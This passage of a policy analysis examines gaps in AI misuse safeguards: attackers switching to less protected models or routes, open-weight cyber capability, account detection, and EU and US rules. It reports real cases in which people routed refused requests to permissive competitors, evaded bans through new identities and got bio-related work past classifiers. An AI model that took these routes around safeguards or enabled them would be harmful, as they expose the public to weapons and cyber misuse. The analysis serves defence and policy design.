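The virologists' platform shows that people do switch models. Its developers knew that their customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they built a fallback that passed sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. This fallback was meant to get an answer, unlike Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5, which sends blocked requests to a weaker model.

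The example depends on the three models being equally capable. FAR.AI also limits its claim to frontier models, so the argument applies much less to a comparison between a company's flagship and its small model. There are objections to applying it even among frontier models.

### Should protection follow capability?

Developers who leave small models lightly protected can argue that safeguards should match what a model can do. In the invented example, an attacker pushed from the flagship to the small model loses 38 of 40 points of uplift, even if nothing on the small model stops them. Anthropic reads the bird flu case this way. Its classifiers pushed the researcher to models that, by its estimate, gave substantially less help than its more capable models would have.

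This reply is right in principle, and protecting every model equally would burden many harmless users for little gain. But it relies on the developer's estimate of $U$, which is often unreliable. Anthropic's evidence for exempting Sonnet 4 was thin in 2025, and Haiku 4.5 came close to the company's previous threshold on one virology task.

The estimate also depends on the user's expertise. Anthropic wrote its 2025 threshold for people with basic technical training, but the bird flu researcher was a working scientist who probably had access to virus samples. Faster data analysis and study planning may help someone like that, even if the model could not guide a novice. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said its older models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous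 biological research. That supports the lighter safeguards, but Anthropic was judging its own models.

Assessing models one at a time can also understate the risk. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that a weak model and a frontier model did better on harmful tasks together than either did alone. However, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that dividing up a task brought only modest gains on cyber questions.

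If protection should follow capability, gaps on the strongest models matter most. In another of Anthropic's September cases, a customer of a different reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the research had legitimate uses and focused on weakening the virus. Two further projects, on venoms and toxins, were largely unblocked because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. A strong model can provide high uplift on subjects its classifiers barely block, so it may add more risk there than a small model with no classifiers at all.

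### Do downloadable models already offer the same help?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. If that model is as capable as a lightly protected commercial one, adding classifiers to the commercial model inconveniences honest users without preventing misuse.

The size of this effect can be estimated for cyber. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measured short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, separately from long simulated attacks on a network.

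| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model on short tasks | Result on a long simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

The long attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

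The open-weight models were also cheaper, and their safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. At advertised prices, a long run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without safeguards that block cyber misuse. By June, an attacker could download a model that did about as well on short tasks, so adding blocking to Opus 4.6 after that would have achieved less. Better free tools also reduce the added risks in the invented example. If they improve by 8 points, the flagship's uplift falls from 40 to 32 and its added risk to 1.6, while the stronger small model's uplift falls from 10 to 2 and its added risk to 0.8. The flagship is then again the more dangerous route.

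A less protected route adds little risk when the model is older or weaker, but it can add much more when the model is a new flagship. Similar abilities become available without the same safeguards months later, and AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. If a flagship has a gap in its cyber coverage, attackers can use those abilities from the day of release, and defenders lose that time.

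The lag may not stay this short for every skill. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart gives some reason to doubt that they will. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. An attacker who needs standard techniques at scale may therefore find a downloadable model good enough, while one who needs a difficult new exploit would still gain a lot from a leading closed model.

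AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about other skills. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites a gap of four to eight months from outside data, but that figure, like Epoch AI's estimate, covers general ability. A developer that wants to justify leaving biological classifiers off a model needs to compare that model with open-weight models in biology.

### Does switching expose the attacker?

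The calculation with three models assumed that trying each one involved no extra effort and no risk of detection. In practice, the attacker may need another account, a new jailbreak and time to learn how the model behaves, and every failed attempt gives a provider a chance to notice. FAR.AI acknowledges this and describes the attacker as racing to find a weak model before their attempts attract attention.

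The virologists' platform is good evidence for this reply. Anthropic began investigating after its classifier blocked a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The block led Anthropic to a whole platform that it might otherwise have missed. An attacker who went straight to a route without classifiers would not have triggered a block.

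The same case also shows how little a ban can disrupt an operator. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told the affected AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Scientists on the platform continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, and the platform handled the switching for them.

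Stolen access also weakens the reply because it exposes someone else. In a criminal case from the same report, an attacker used a victim's stolen AI service key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Having to switch routes therefore hinders a lone beginner much more than an organised group. It also hinders misuse more in biology, where a novice may need help for months, than in hacking, where a few hours on one weak route may be enough. Developers should count this difficulty as extra protection where their monitoring is good, but they cannot use it to justify offering a route they do not monitor.

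### Which remedies would help

An inventory of surfaces is the easiest way to fix accidental gaps. Anthropic promised one in 2025 and still missed its contractor platforms, because staff did not think misuse could happen there. A better inventory would start with the computers that serve the model and list every system that can send them requests. Staff could then send the same prohibited test questions through each one and investigate any surface where none are flagged.

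The list should include other organisations' systems. The summer's hacking incidents took place in third-party environments, and Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The list would not close gaps that a developer has chosen to leave.

A common minimum, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, addresses the differences between developers. The three-model calculation strongly supports it, since raising the weakest company to a moderate level helped far more than improving the best ones. Its main weakness is that it would have to bind the developers least inclined to adopt it. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry, partly because some of the strongest protections might be impossible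 without collective action.

**Extending classifiers to smaller models** is easier to justify now that cascades have reduced the compute they need, and Anthropic has done it for its newest Haiku. After Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, another unprotected model. Classifiers on both models would have closed that route within Claude, though the benefit would have been modest if Anthropic was right that the models helped little.

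Developers can also extend coverage to new hazards. Anthropic's September report describes six cases of people using Claude to work on conventional weapons, including guided rockets and drone swarms. The company had recently launched classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives.

**Account-level detection** raises $s$, and it can catch misuse that looks innocent when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that classifiers alone could not separate harmful from beneficial research, and that providers also needed stored data, trusted access programmes, and information about accounts and institutions. This takes a lot of sorting. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

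Detection can also come too late. One user built a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service with Claude's help. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on local models and kept working.

**Sharing warnings between developers** would make switching between their models riskier for attackers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each company has a 30% chance of identifying an attacker who tries its model. Without sharing, an attacker banned by one company can still try the others. If the companies all act on each other's warnings, only $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of attackers get past the first two and reach the third. Anthropic says it already passes findings to other companies when an operation spans several platforms. But as the virologists' platform shows, warnings about old accounts do little once the operator has new identities.

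Outside audits are useful because a company tends to check the places it already worries about. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published an original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. This suggests that a reviewer can get a company to correct its account.

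But METR's review concerned a different subject from the contractor gap. A reviewer who had read only the report's biology section could not have found the gap either, because Anthropic did not know about it. To find such gaps, auditors need a complete list of surfaces and permission to test the live systems.

An inventory with live tests should come first, because it takes few resources and covers gaps that nobody has assessed. After that, developers would gain most by closing gaps on their strongest models, where uplift over free tools is greatest. A minimum standard shared across companies could help more than either step, but no company can set one alone.

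### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a rule on consistent safeguards. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

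The code does not require signatories to use the same safeguards on every model or product. They must choose safeguards that suit how they release and distribute a model and that are robust enough against jailbreaks. Under the code, measures should also be proportionate to the risk, which supports lighter protection for weaker models. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates a safeguard.

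The most relevant duty requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office a report before selling a model. The report must describe the versions the signatory will sell or use, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations". Because this covers versions in use as well as those on sale, it could plausibly extend to a contractor platform. Reporting would reveal deliberate differences to the regulator, though not necessarily to the public, but would miss any that the company had not noticed.

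The code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to their most capable model versions and to those with the fewest safety measures. This requirement helps outsiders measure what a model can do, but it does not mandate testing every route through which people use the model.

Smaller models can qualify for lighter treatment if they are "similarly safe or safer" than a model the company has already assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a signatory need not give evaluators the same access to such a model and may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. If regulators read the clause this way, it rewards companies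 for protecting their models consistently.

The code's one exemption based on open-weight models lets a company skip protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. The code has no matching exemption from safeguards against misuse, so a signatory that wanted weaker safeguards for the same reason would have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable under the code's general test.

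California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's February 2026 policy announcement. As Anthropic describes them, the laws do not require the same safeguards across models or products. A framework could still help if the developer promised in it to test every surface, because outsiders could then compare that promise with what the company did.
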